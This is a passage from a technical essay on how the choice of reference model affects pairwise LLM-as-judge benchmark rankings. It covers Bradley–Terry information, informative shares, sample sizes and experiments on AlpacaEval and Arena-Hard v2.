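This is the curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak. A sharp peak means that the data rule out strengths only slightly different from the best estimate, whereas a flat one leaves many strengths plausible. Statisticians call the size of the curvature the Fisher information, and here each prompt contributes p(1 − p) to it. *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) notes that estimating Bradley–Terry strengths is a logistic regression, so the usual large-sample formula for that method applies:

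Standard error of the estimated strength = 1 / √[N · p(1 − p)]

With 500 prompts, the standard error is 0.09 for a model that wins half of them and 0.21 for a model that wins 4.7%. With the reference 3 units above B, it would take about 2,300 prompts to separate A from B as well as the matched reference does with 500.

The loss is slow at first and then steep. A model that wins 80% of prompts still yields 64% of the maximum information per prompt, but this falls to 36% at a 90% win rate, 19% at 95%, and 4% at 99%. GPT-4's score on the first version of AlpacaEval therefore carried less than a fifth of the information the 805 prompts could have supplied. The top score in LLM Stats' Arena-Hard v2 table, 86.2%, carries a little under half of the maximum.

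At a win rate of exactly 0% or 100%, the fit fails because the best-fitting strength is infinite. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021), a theoretical paper on when Bradley–Terry estimates exist and how accurate they are, shows that their accuracy depends on both the gaps between strengths and which pairs are compared. Its error bound uses the Fisher information because that quantity reflects both.

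The most informative pairs are hard to choose in advance because, as *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) explains, the best design depends on the model strengths that the comparisons are meant to measure. An adaptive method can use earlier results to choose later pairs. *Decentralized Arena* (2025), a benchmark in which language models judge one another, uses binary search to find each model's approximate rank, then makes most of its comparisons between neighbors in the ranking, whose win rates against each other are near 50%. A fixed reference cannot adapt, and on a long list it will be close in strength to some models and far from others. A reference that separates the strongest models well may therefore compress the scores of the weakest, and vice versa.

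### A reference that turned out to be too weak

*Language Model Council* (2024) ran into this problem in a trial run on 5% of its data. The study had 20 models give advice on emotional dilemmas and judge one another's answers, with GPT-4-0613 as the reference model. The other models beat GPT-4-0613 so often that the leaders' scores overlapped. The paper suggests that its answers may have been too short, since they averaged 173 words against a suggested limit of 250. Replacing it with Qwen-1.5-32B, which had finished in the middle of the trial ranking, made the top models much easier to tell apart.

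General reputation would have suggested the opposite. In the Arena ratings that the paper lists, GPT-4-0613 ranked fifth of the 20 models and Qwen-1.5-32B ranked 17th. The calculation depends on a model's strength on this set of prompts, according to this judge, and that can differ greatly from its standing elsewhere.

### The informative share

Don-Yehiya and colleagues measure the loss without assuming the Bradley–Terry model. They count how often two test models receive different verdicts against the same reference on the same prompt. If both receive the same verdict, that prompt gives no reason to rank one above the other. With M test models and N prompts, the informative share is

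I = (number of cases in which vᵢₐ ≠ vᵢᵦ) / [N · M(M − 1)/2]

where a case is one prompt i and one pair of test models a and b, and vᵢₐ is the verdict on model a's answer to prompt i.

With 21 test models, there are 210 pairs. If 8 models beat the reference on a prompt and 13 lose, the two models in a pair get different verdicts in 8 × 13 = 104 pairs, or 50%. If only one model beats the reference, that number falls to 20 pairs, or 10%, and if none does, it falls to zero. With only wins and losses, the most even split is 10 to 11, which gives the maximum of 110 pairs, or 52%. This maximum approaches one half as the number of models grows, so even in the best case about half of all pairs get matching verdicts on any given prompt.

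If two models each have probability p of beating the reference, and their results are independent, they receive different verdicts with probability 2p(1 − p). This informative share is exactly twice the information per prompt. In the example with A and B, the two models receive different verdicts on about 250 of the 500 prompts against the matched reference, and A has the better verdict on 150 of these. Against the reference 3 units above B, they receive different verdicts on only about 55 prompts, and A has the better one on 33. A's share of the informative prompts is 60% both times. Under Bradley–Terry, changing the reference's strength changes how many prompts are informative but not each model's share of them.

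Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured the share for 22 reference models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2, with DeepSeek-V3 as judge. OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22, had the lowest share, at 45.5%. Llama 4 Maverick, near the bottom of the ranking, had the next lowest, at 50.9%. The benchmark's official reference for its hard prompts, o3-mini, had the highest, at 61.1%. Seventeen of the 22 references were between 56% and 61%, so apart from the extremes, the choice of reference made little difference to the share.

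Most of these shares are above the one-half ceiling because the judge used five grades, so two models that both lose to the reference count as different if one loses narrowly and the other clearly.

That also qualifies the most striking figure in the study. With o3 as the reference, o3 defeated all the other models on about 500 of the 750 prompts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that two thirds of the evaluation budget is wasted, since those prompts say nothing about the order of the losers. This would be right for plain wins and losses, but it does not fit their own informative share. If those 500 prompts contributed nothing, the other 250 could produce a share of at most 28%, even with the models spread evenly over all five grades. The measured share was 45.5%, so a good part of it must come from prompts that o3 won, where some models lost by less than others. (The count is of prompts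 on which no model beat o3, so it may include some ties as well.)

### How many prompts a close comparison needs

The informative share leads to an estimate of how large a benchmark must be. Don-Yehiya and colleagues use the sign test, which looks only at prompts where two models received different verdicts and asks whether one model had the better verdict more often than chance would explain. They want a 5% risk of declaring a winner when there is no real difference, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If the better model has the better verdict on a fraction q of the informative prompts, the standard approximation for the number of informative prompts is

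n = { [1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(q(1 − q))] / (q − 0.5) }²

For q = 0.55, the numerator is 1.241 and the denominator is 0.05. Their ratio is about 24.8, and its square, rounded up, is 617. Dividing 617 by the informative share gives the total number of prompts.

| Split of informative prompts | Informative prompts needed | Total at a 61% share (o3-mini) | Total at a 45% share (o3) |
|---|---|---|---|
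| 55–45 | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60–40 | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65–35 | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70–30 | 37 | 61 | 83 |

With 750 prompts, Arena-Hard v2 is large enough to detect a 60–40 split reliably with all 22 references, but too small to detect a 55–45 split reliably with any of them. A and B split roughly 60–40 in the example, where the judge gave only wins and losses. Separating them would take about 300 prompts with the matched reference and about 1,400 with the reference 3 units above B.

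The measured difference between the best and worst references is much smaller than that. By the same formula, 750 prompts are enough to detect a split of about 56–44 with o3-mini as the reference and 57–43 with o3. Using o3 raises the number of prompts needed by about a third. For close models, the small number of prompts is a bigger obstacle than the choice of reference, at least among these 22.

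The totals are approximate because Don-Yehiya and colleagues divide by a share averaged over all pairs of models, which they acknowledge may not suit every size of difference. Two very similar models may receive identical verdicts more often than the average pair, and would then need more prompts than the table lists. A leaderboard also involves many comparisons, and with an 80% chance of detecting each real difference, it would miss about one in five.

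A 55–45 split corresponds to about 35 points on Arena's scale, if the judge and Arena's voters see the same differences. That is most of the 45-point gap between first and 29th place in the November 2026 Arena table, so a benchmark of this size is unlikely to rank adjacent models in that table reliably.

Evidence from older models also supports this. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, compared automatic rankings of 18 models with Arena's, first for all pairs and then for pairs with similar Arena ratings, leaving out pairs that the human votes could not separate. With GPT-4o judging answers to AlpacaEval's prompts, Kendall's tau was about 0.25 lower for pairs within about 40 points of each other than for all pairs. Agreement was also lower for similarly rated pairs when the judge compared every pair of models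 directly or scored answers one at a time, so a fixed reference cannot be the only cause.

### Prompts of unequal difficulty

The calculations with A and B assume each model has the same strength on every prompt, but real models are better at some tasks than others. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) drops this assumption by training a language model to output a separate set of Bradley–Terry strengths for each prompt it reads. The difficulty term in AlpacaEval's length-control equation also relaxes the assumption.

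A strong reference whose ability varies across prompts hides less of the difference between two models than its average strength suggests. In the earlier example, the reference was 3 units stronger than B. If that is an average, and the reference is no better than B on 200 of the 500 prompts and 5 units better on the other 300, A scores 24.5% and B scores 20.4%. The two models receive different verdicts on about 105 prompts instead of 55, and about 100 of those are among the 200 where the reference is no better than B.

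The ranking then depends almost entirely on those 200 prompts. This does no harm in the example, because A is better than B by the same amount everywhere. But suppose the reference is excellent at mathematics and ordinary at creative writing. A test model that is much better than its rivals at mathematics would gain almost nothing, since it would still lose nearly every mathematics prompt, while a small advantage in creative writing would clearly raise its win rate. How much each kind of prompt counts therefore depends on the reference's strengths and weaknesses.

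Uneven difficulty can also make a reference worse than its win rates suggest. If p varies from prompt to prompt, the average information is

average of p(1 − p) = W(1 − W) − variance of p

where W is the overall win rate. A model might score 50% by winning half the prompts every time and losing the other half every time. W(1 − W) would then have its highest possible value, 0.25, but the variance of p would also be 0.25, and the information would be zero. A second model slightly better or worse than the first could get exactly the same verdicts. A win rate near 50% is therefore no guarantee of an informative reference, and counting verdicts that actually differ is a safer check.

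### Using the size of each win

The sign test ignores how far apart two verdicts are. If A narrowly beats the reference and B ties with it, that counts as much as a clear win for A and a clear loss for B. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test gives larger differences more weight. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried it in a simulation. In 143 of their 4,620 combinations of a reference and two test models, one test model led the other by about 5 points. They drew prompts at random from those 143 until the test detected the difference 80% of the time. This took about 930 prompts, whereas the sign test would need 1,143 at the same average informative share of 54%.

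The comparison probably overstates the saving, because the simulation code selects combinations with an edge between 5 and 6 points, while the figure of 1,143 is for an edge of exactly 5. At 5.5 points, the sign-test formula gives about 940. Even 930 prompts is more than Arena-Hard v2 contains.

Asking for grades can also make the verdicts worse. When Gao and colleagues used Arena-Hard's prompts with an early version of GPT-4 as the reference, five-grade verdicts usually agreed less with Arena than a plain choice between two answers. Kendall's tau fell from 0.83 to 0.75 with GPT-4o as judge and from 0.76 to 0.67 with Llama-3.1-70B, but rose from 0.58 to 0.74 with Qwen-2.5-72B. These rankings counted a clear win three times as much as a narrow one, as Arena-Hard does, so the weighting may explain part of the drop.

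A small test in *Language Model Council* suggests another reason. Its 20 judges compared answers to one dilemma in both orders. After the swap, they favored the same answer 91% of the time with plain options and 80% with graded options, even though the developers didn't count changes in the size of the preference as inconsistent. Finer grades thus seem to have made the judges less consistent about which answer was better.

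### Noise that counts as information

The informative share counts any difference between two verdicts, even those due to chance. A judge that tossed a coin on every prompt would produce a share of about 50% but no information about the models. Real judges are better than that, but about a fifth of GPT-4.1's verdicts changed between Yorke's repeated runs. Two identical sets of answers, judged separately, would therefore have a substantial informative share.

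Noisy verdicts also affect methods that seek out close matches. In simulations of ranking from pairwise comparisons, *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) found that choosing the most uncertain pairs gave the best rankings at low and moderate noise. The advantage was less consistent at higher noise, since a pair can look uncertain only because its results are unreliable.

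Noise does not seem to account for most of the differences in informative share among the 22 references on Arena-Hard v2. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that references with higher shares produced rankings closer to the all-pairs ranking, and that the share explained 59% of the variation in how closely the rankings agreed.

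## Experiments that change the reference model

Researchers can test how much a ranking depends on the reference model by changing only the reference and keeping the prompts, answers and judge the same. Two studies have done this with 20 or more references. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that models near the middle of the ranking make the best references and that the strongest model makes the worst. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) found no clear rule. The two sets of results are more compatible than these conclusions suggest.

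### Twenty-two models take turns

Don-Yehiya and colleagues had five judges compare all 22 models with one another on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2, which produced 866,250 verdicts (231 pairings × 750 prompts × 5 judges). The judges were DeepSeek-V3, two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-OSS and two of Alibaba's Qwen3, all open models. The team could then test every model as the reference using the same verdicts. For o3, for example, they ranked the models using only the 21 pairings that included it, and compared the result with the same judge's ranking from all 231 pairings.

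With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, using Gemma 3 27B as the reference produced the ranking closest to the all-pairs ranking. Kendall's tau was 0.957, meaning that the two rankings ordered 5 of the 231 pairs of models differently. The worst reference was o3, with a tau of 0.818 and 21 pairs ordered differently. The average tau over all the references was 0.92, or about 9 pairs. Agreement was lower for references near the top or bottom of the ranking, so plotting it against the reference's own rank gave an inverted U.

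The appendix has the results for the other four judges. These are the taus for some of the references:

| Reference | GPT-OSS 120B | GPT-OSS 20B | Qwen3 235B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.948 | 0.957 | 0.965 | 0.939 |
| o1 | 0.939 | 0.948 | 0.957 | 0.965 |
| o3-mini | 0.922 | 0.853 | 0.948 | 0.965 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.896 | 0.835 | 0.948 | 0.957 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.922 | 0.905 | 0.827 | 0.835 |
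| o4-mini | 0.766 | 0.835 | 0.948 | 0.913 |
| o3 | 0.662 | 0.766 | 0.801 | 0.818 |
| Average of all 22 | 0.884 | 0.873 | 0.902 | 0.904 |

o3 was the worst reference with every judge, but the others moved around. Gemma 3 27B, the best reference with DeepSeek-V3, was below average with GPT-OSS 20B. Llama 4 Maverick tied for second worst with both Qwen3 judges but was above average with both GPT-OSS judges. Some of this is to be expected, because the judges rank the models differently, and a model in the middle of one judge's ranking may be near the end of another's. A developer therefore cannot pick a middling reference once and assume that it will stay middling when the judge changes.

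A strong model can also be a good reference. GPT-4.5 and o1, which did well as references with all four judges, were both OpenAI flagships. The mediocrity that Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe is relative to the models under test.

The team repeated the experiment on AlpacaEval's prompts with 11 older models and DeepSeek-V3 as judge. Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B were the best references, each with a tau of 0.964, which means one pair of models out of 55 was in a different order. Falcon 40B, a weak model for this group, was the worst at 0.600, or 11 pairs. A preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, probably AlpacaEval 2's official reference, was second worst at 0.782.

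Using more prompts improves the rankings for most reference models, but not for o3. The team drew random subsets of 50 to 750 Arena-Hard prompts and compared the resulting rankings with Arena's human ranking. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the all-pairs ranking agreed with the human ranking about equally well at every subset size. Single-reference rankings improved with more prompts and, on average, agreed with the human ranking nearly as well as the all-pairs ranking did by about 600 prompts. With o3 as the reference, agreement was still far lower at the largest sizes.

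The experiment may exaggerate the harm that o3 would do as the reference model on the real benchmark. The standard Bradley–Terry fit does not account for the size of a win, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues reduced the judges' five grades to win, tie or loss before ranking the models. This turned nearly all the verdicts into identical losses on the roughly 500 prompts where no model beat o3. Arena-Hard's own scoring gives extra weight to heavy losses, which preserves some of the differences among models that all lost.

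### Does the reference matter as much as the judge?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also compared every ranking with Arena's human ranking as of September 11, 2025. Their summary table and their appendix give slightly different ranges:

| Judge | All-pairs ranking against people | Worst to best reference against people (summary) | Worst to best reference against people (appendix) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.495 | 0.371 to 0.562 | – |
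| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.514 | 0.371 to 0.581 | 0.305 to 0.590 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.419 | 0.200 to 0.505 | 0.200 to 0.495 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.429 | 0.276 to 0.505 | 0.295 to 0.505 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.333 | 0.229 to 0.410 | 0.257 to 0.419 |

The best and worst judges differ by 0.514 − 0.333 = 0.181, which the paper's text misprints as 1.81. The best and worst references differ by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. The team concludes that the choice of reference matters about as much as the choice of judge, and often more. (The summary also puts DeepSeek-V3's agreement with its own all-pairs ranking at 0.844 to 0.983, instead of the 0.818 to 0.957 in the main results. None of these discrepancies is large enough to change the general picture.)

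This comparison exaggerates the reference's effect relative to the judge's, because there were 22 references and only five judges. The gap between the best and worst in a group tends to grow with the group's size. In samples from a bell curve, it averages 3.8 standard deviations for 22 items and 2.3 for five. The standard deviation is a fairer measure. It is about 0.07 across the five judges and, for the four judges in the appendix, between 0.04 and 0.07 across the references. By this measure, the judge matters at least as much as the reference.

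Much of the gap between references also comes from o3. Without it, the gaps in the appendix shrink from 0.16–0.30 to 0.13–0.17. The safest conclusion is that a benchmark should avoid a reference that beats nearly every other model. Among the other 21 models, the choice of reference seems to matter somewhat less than the choice of judge.

In the same data, the ranking from a typical single reference matched human rankings about as well as the all-pairs ranking did, with less than a tenth of the verdicts. With GPT-OSS 120B as judge, the average tau over the 22 references was 0.510, compared with 0.514 for all pairs, and 14 of the references scored slightly higher than all pairs. With Qwen3 8B as judge, the references averaged 0.343, compared with 0.333 for all pairs.

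Reproducing a judge's all-pairs ranking is therefore a different goal from matching human preferences. With GPT-OSS 120B, references that did well at one also tended to do well at the other (correlation 0.67). But this too depends on o3, and the correlation falls to about 0.30 without o3.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found a small advantage for comparing every pair of models. Its all-pairs ranking of 20 models had a tau with Arena about 0.04 higher than length-controlled AlpacaEval's. The AlpacaEval ranking used the benchmark's official reference model, so a better reference might have closed some of the gap.

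### Human votes against one reference

Xu and colleagues first tested single references without any language-model judge. They took about 55,000 public human votes from Arena, covering 64 models, and chose the 10 models with the most votes as references. For each reference, they kept only the votes involving that model, ranked the other models by their win rates against it, and compared the result with Arena's official ranking.

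| Reference | Votes | Tau with Arena's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Instant 1 | 4,136 | 0.583 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 6,165 | 0.575 |
| Vicuna-33B | 3,720 | 0.547 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4,122 | 0.538 |
| Claude 1 | 3,978 | 0.517 |
| Vicuna-13B | 3,448 | 0.501 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 3,545 | 0.497 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7,083 | 0.470 |
| Claude 2.1 | 5,583 | 0.433 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 7,387 | 0.399 |

Even with the best reference, only about 79% of pairs were in the same order as in the official ranking. These taus are lower than those of most automatic benchmarks, which is odd because people made every comparison here. Xu and colleagues warn that the two sets of figures cover different numbers of models.

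A shortage of votes probably explains much of the problem. Spread over 63 opponents, Vicuna-13B's votes come to about 55 per opponent and GPT-4 Turbo's to about 117, while AlpacaEval has 805 prompts for each test model. A rough formula gives the effect on tau when both the true strengths and the errors follow bell curves:

tau ≈ (2/π) · arcsin[ σ / √(σ² + ε²) ]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the models' true strengths and ε is the standard error of each estimated strength. The 20 references that Xu and colleagues later used on AlpacaEval have Arena ratings with a standard deviation of about 82 points, which makes σ about 0.47. With 55 votes per opponent, ε is about 0.27 and tau is about 0.67. With 117 votes, ε is 0.18 and tau is 0.76. Sampling error alone would keep tau well below 1 even for a perfectly chosen reference.

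The real limit is lower, because Arena did not spread its votes evenly and some models were never compared with the reference. Each opponent was also compared with the reference on different prompts, so the choice of prompts could raise or lower a model's score. A benchmark avoids this by giving every model the same prompts.

GPT-4 Turbo had the most votes, so sampling error does not explain why it came last. The three references with the lowest taus were among the four with the most votes. GPT-4 Turbo was also the strongest model on the list, and the pattern within the ranking is consistent with its being too strong for most of its opponents. When Xu and colleagues divided the models into quarters by Arena rating, GPT-4 Turbo was the best reference for ordering the top quarter but a poor one for the rest. The best reference for the bottom quarter came from the quarter just above it. An uneven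 choice of opponents could also have contributed, because GPT-4 Turbo appeared only in November 2023 and may have been compared with few of the older, weaker models.

### Twenty references on AlpacaEval

The second experiment used AlpacaEval's 805 prompts and its usual judge. Xu and colleagues had the judge compare 46 test models with each of 20 reference models, about 740,000 comparisons in all, and measured how well each resulting ranking agreed with Arena's May 2024 ranking. They grouped the references into four tiers by Arena rating.

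| Tier of reference | References | Average tau | Lowest and highest tau | Tau for pairs within 2 points | Tau for pairs within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (strongest) | 5 | 0.745 | 0.731, 0.771 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.752 | 0.728, 0.795 | −0.01 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.742 | 0.723, 0.755 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 4 (weakest) | 3 | 0.705 | 0.673, 0.725 | 0.14 | 0.30 |

The top three tiers of reference models produced rankings that agreed with Arena almost equally well overall. Rankings made with the weakest references agreed least with Arena overall but most on pairs of models with similar scores. They also had the smallest average distance between a model's rank on the benchmark and its rank on Arena. Xu and colleagues conclude that there is no clear strategy for choosing a reference, even when a developer knows how strong the test models are.

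The advantage of weak references on close pairs may come from how the team defined "close". A pair counts as close if the benchmark's own scores for the two models are within 2 or 5 points. Against a very weak reference, win rates bunch near 100%, so two models can be 2 points apart even when one is clearly stronger. The "close" pairs for a weak reference therefore probably include some that are easy to rank.

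The four references with the lowest Arena ratings, ChatGLM2-6B, Qwen-14B, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-13B, also have the four lowest taus. If taus were unrelated to ratings, the chance of this would be about 1 in 4,800. That figure overstates the evidence, because the pattern was not predicted in advance and three of the four are only slightly below the references ranked just above them. ChatGLM2-6B is well below the rest in both rating and agreement. The tiers partly hide the pattern because Llama-2-13B is in tier 3, where it is the lowest of eight and has little effect on the average.

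There is no such pattern at the upper end. The best reference was Yi-34B-Chat, a second-tier model, which scored 0.795. Mixtral 8x7B has almost the same Arena rating but scored 0.748, so being in the middle does not explain Yi-34B-Chat's higher score.

### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

The range of references is a better explanation for the lack of a clear pattern on AlpacaEval than the shortage of human votes, which can't be the cause because every test model answered the same 805 prompts. Xu and colleagues say that their 20 references include GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval's official reference, but their table of results doesn't list it. The strongest models in the table, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, won 45% and 41% of prompts against GPT-4 Turbo. The experiment apparently had no reference comparable to o3, which accounted for much of the effect in the other study.

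The judges also reported their verdicts differently. If Xu and colleagues kept AlpacaEval 2's probabilities, a model that almost beat a strong reference got more credit than one that lost badly. Don-Yehiya and colleagues discarded information about how close each loss was, which would have made strong references look worse. Anyone with the AlpacaEval verdicts could easily test this by rounding each probability to a win or a loss and ranking the models again.

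The two studies also used different pools of models. The references in Xu and colleagues' study span almost 350 Arena points, and when models are that far apart, almost any reference will put most pairs in the right order. Don-Yehiya and colleagues chose 22 models, all recent. Their rankings also covered fewer models, which makes tau more sensitive to each pair. Reversing one pair changes tau by about 0.01 in a ranking of 21 models and by 0.002 in a ranking of 46. These differences help explain why the standard deviation of tau across references was only 0.024 in Xu and colleagues' experiment, at most about half of what Don-Yehiya and colleagues found against the same kind of human ranking.

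The effect can still be visible in a wide pool, however. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' small AlpacaEval experiment also mixed strong and weak models, and its taus ranged from 0.600 to 0.964. It compared each ranking with the judge's own all-pairs ranking, so only the reference changed. A comparison with human rankings also includes disagreements between the judge and the voters, many of which remain whichever reference is used.

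Both sets of data are consistent with the rule that a reference far stronger or weaker than nearly all the test models is a poor choice, but neither study gives a reliable way to choose among the others. WildBench's three references fit this too. In Xu and colleagues' analysis of 21 models, Claude 3 Haiku, the reference of middle strength, had a tau of 0.890 with Arena, while the stronger and weaker references each had 0.852. The difference means that Haiku put only about four more pairs of models in the same order as Arena.

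### Models less than two points apart

All these taus are averages over pairs of models that often differ greatly in ability. A developer who has just trained a new version of a model usually has a narrower question, such as whether a two-point gain is real. Xu and colleagues took two points as the typical improvement in recent papers that use AlpacaEval. They also report that more than 90% of recent papers on preference optimization, which trains models on pairs of better and worse answers, use no other evaluation of this kind.

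They therefore recalculated each benchmark's agreement with Arena using only pairs of models with similar scores.

| Benchmark | Every pair | Within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.08 |

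A tau of 0.20 means that the benchmark and the voters agreed on 60% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Length control improved AlpacaEval's agreement with voters across all pairs but lowered it for close pairs. MixEval-Hard's agreement fell even further, although it does not compare answers with a reference model's, so using a reference model cannot be the main reason for the drop.

Random error would produce a large drop even with a perfect judge. An AlpacaEval win rate near the middle of the scale has a standard error of more than one point, so a two-point gap between two models is often within random error. Arena's ratings also contain errors. Gao and colleagues found a smaller drop, but they chose pairs by Arena rating, whereas a developer has to interpret the benchmark score.

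The figure of 0.20 is imprecise. For length-controlled AlpacaEval, tau was 0.28 for pairs within one point and 0.23 for pairs within 0.3 points, both higher than 0.20 even though those pairs should be harder to rank. Most leaderboard pairs are also unrelated models from different companies. Two versions of the same model make many of the same mistakes, which could make a small improvement easier to detect. However, Xu and colleagues point out that very similar answers are hard for a judge to tell apart. Their data don't show which effect is larger, but they give little reason to trust a two-point gain on its own.

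### A reference from the same family

One case suggests that a reference model can distort rankings even when it is well matched in strength. *Language Model Council* switched to Qwen-1.5-32B as its reference after a trial run. In the full test, a larger model from the same family, Qwen-1.5-110B, came first with a score of 65.6, ahead of GPT-4o at 59.2. This was unexpected because GPT-4o was 123 points ahead of Qwen-1.5-110B on Arena at the time, enough to win about two thirds of their head-to-head votes.

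*Language Model Council* raises the possibility of "successor bias", in which a reference model gives an unfair advantage to larger or newer models from its own family. This could happen if, for example, a larger model writes answers that are similar to the reference model's but usually a little better, so judges pick them consistently. A model with a different style might be just as good overall but win less often.

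The evidence for a family advantage is thin. Like Qwen-1.5-110B, Qwen-1.5-72B is larger than the reference and from the same family, but it scored 48.7, slightly below the reference's own 50, so any family advantage was not general. Qwen-1.5-110B may simply have been good at giving advice. The team asked 102 people to judge answers from nine of the models, and they largely agreed with the language-model judges about which were best. But the human study used the same design as the main test, so it may have shared any bias from the reference. A full run with a reference from another family would be a better check, but the team considered a more systematic search for references beyond its budget.

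The trial also gave only a rough indication of the new reference's strength. Qwen-1.5-32B ranked in the middle in the trial but sixth of 20 in the full ranking.

If successor bias is real, it is a different problem from a reference that is too strong or too weak. A family advantage would break the Bradley–Terry assumption, so changing the reference could reorder the models even with an unlimited number of prompts.

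## When a judge's preferences are not transitive

A fixed reference can rank test models correctly only if their results against it carry over to comparisons between the models themselves. A judge's preferences can prevent this in two ways. In what researchers often call "hard" non-transitivity, the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no ranking of the three fits this cycle. In "soft" non-transitivity, the verdicts fit a ranking, but A's win rate against C differs from what the Bradley–Terry model predicts from A's win rate against B and B's against C.

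### Reversing two models without a cycle

Size mismatches alone can change a ranking. Suppose A beats B on 55% of prompts, and a benchmark could use either R or S as its reference:

| Test model | Win rate against R | Win rate against S |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 75% |
| B | 65% | 80% |
| R | 50% | 60% |

These preferences contain no cycle, because in the order A, B, R, S each model beats every later one more than half the time. Yet A ranks above B when R is the reference and below B when S is. From the results against R, Bradley–Terry predicts scores against S of 78% for A and 74% for B. The actual scores differ from these predictions by only three and six points, enough to reverse the two models.

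Many size mismatches don't change the ranking. The ranking is the same under every reference as long as the better of any two models has the higher win rate against every third model. This condition holds under Bradley–Terry, but also under many other patterns of win rates.

Models can form a cycle even when the judge ranks them consistently on every prompt. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) describes the Condorcet paradox, in which three people with consistent rankings produce a cyclic majority. The same can happen with prompts in place of people. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of coding, mathematics and writing prompts, and the judge ranks three models A > B > C on coding, B > C > A on mathematics, and C > A > B on writing. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two thirds of the prompts.

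### Twenty models on AlpacaEval

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, by Xu, Ruis, Rocktäschel and Kirk, measures both failures on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. The judge compared each pair of answers in both orders, twice per order, and the team averaged the four probabilities. An average between 47.5% and 52.5% counted as a tie. Violations therefore included both cycles and patterns such as A tying with B and B tying with C while A beats C. For four trios of models, the table gives the share of prompts with a violation and the share that remains when ties no longer count, leaving only cycles.

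| Trio | GPT-4 Turbo as judge: all / cycles | GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge: all / cycles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B | 4.0% / 0.2% | 21.4% / 1.1% |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet | 6.0% / 1.2% | 22.5% / 0.2% |
| Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B | 4.0% / 1.0% | 22.9% / 1.9% |
| Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 (March 2023) | 8.4% / 2.9% | 20.9% / 2.0% |

Most violations thus involve ties. Tossing a coin for each verdict would produce a cycle on 25% of prompts, so both judges produced far fewer cycles than chance would. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, this is weak evidence of good judgment. The team suggests that once the effects of the two answer orders cancel out, other fixed biases decide its verdicts, and such biases can prevent cycles. For example, a judge that always chose the longer answer would never produce one.

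In comparisons between whole models, the team found no cycles among the 20 when it averaged all four verdicts. When it instead drew one of the four at random for each comparison, it found a cycle in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. These three models are within about three points of each other on the AlpacaEval leaderboard.

Even with all four verdicts, some win rates were larger or smaller than the others implied. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o split their prompts evenly, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo should therefore have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%.

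The team then used each of the 20 models in turn as the reference. Only four of the 20 models had the same rank in all 20 rankings. On average, 61% of the models had the same rank in any two rankings.

### Do these rank changes require intransitivity?

A transitive judge could produce much the same unstable ranks that the team attributes to non-transitive preferences. Exact rank is a demanding measure. If 12 of 20 models keep their rank and the other eight swap places in neighboring pairs, the two rankings still agree on 186 of 190 pairs, a Kendall's tau of 0.96.

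Many of the 20 models are also very close in strength. In the all-pairs ranking, on the chess scale that Arena uses, Mistral Large, Llama-3-8B and Mistral Medium are within one point of each other, as are Yi-34B and Qwen1.5-72B. With 805 plain wins and losses against a well-matched reference, the difference between two models' ratings has a standard error of about 17 points. If the all-pairs ratings were the true strengths and the errors were independent for each reference, we would expect only about three of the 20 models to keep their rank in all 20 rankings, compared with the four found in the experiment.

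This estimate is rough. The real errors are made smaller by every ranking using the same prompts and the same answers from the test models, but larger by badly matched references. Vicuna-13B, for example, is so much weaker than the rest that the five strongest models would all score between 93% and 97% against it. Still, the estimate is close enough to the observed result that the unstable ranks alone are not evidence of intransitivity.

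The 72% result is also weak evidence. If the three win rates had independent errors, the gap between 68% and 72% would be about one and a half standard errors. The shared prompts probably reduce the error, but the example is one of 1,140 possible trios, some of which would show a gap this large by chance.

The informative share did not fully explain why some of Don-Yehiya and colleagues' references worked better than others. The remaining differences could come from intransitivity, noise or something else. The team assumes that transitivity holds well enough once a benchmark averages hundreds of verdicts. It has released its verdicts, so others could test this assumption by splitting the prompts in half. A reversal found in one half would usually recur in the other if it came from a real mismatch, but would often disappear if it came from noise.

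### Position bias and shifting criteria

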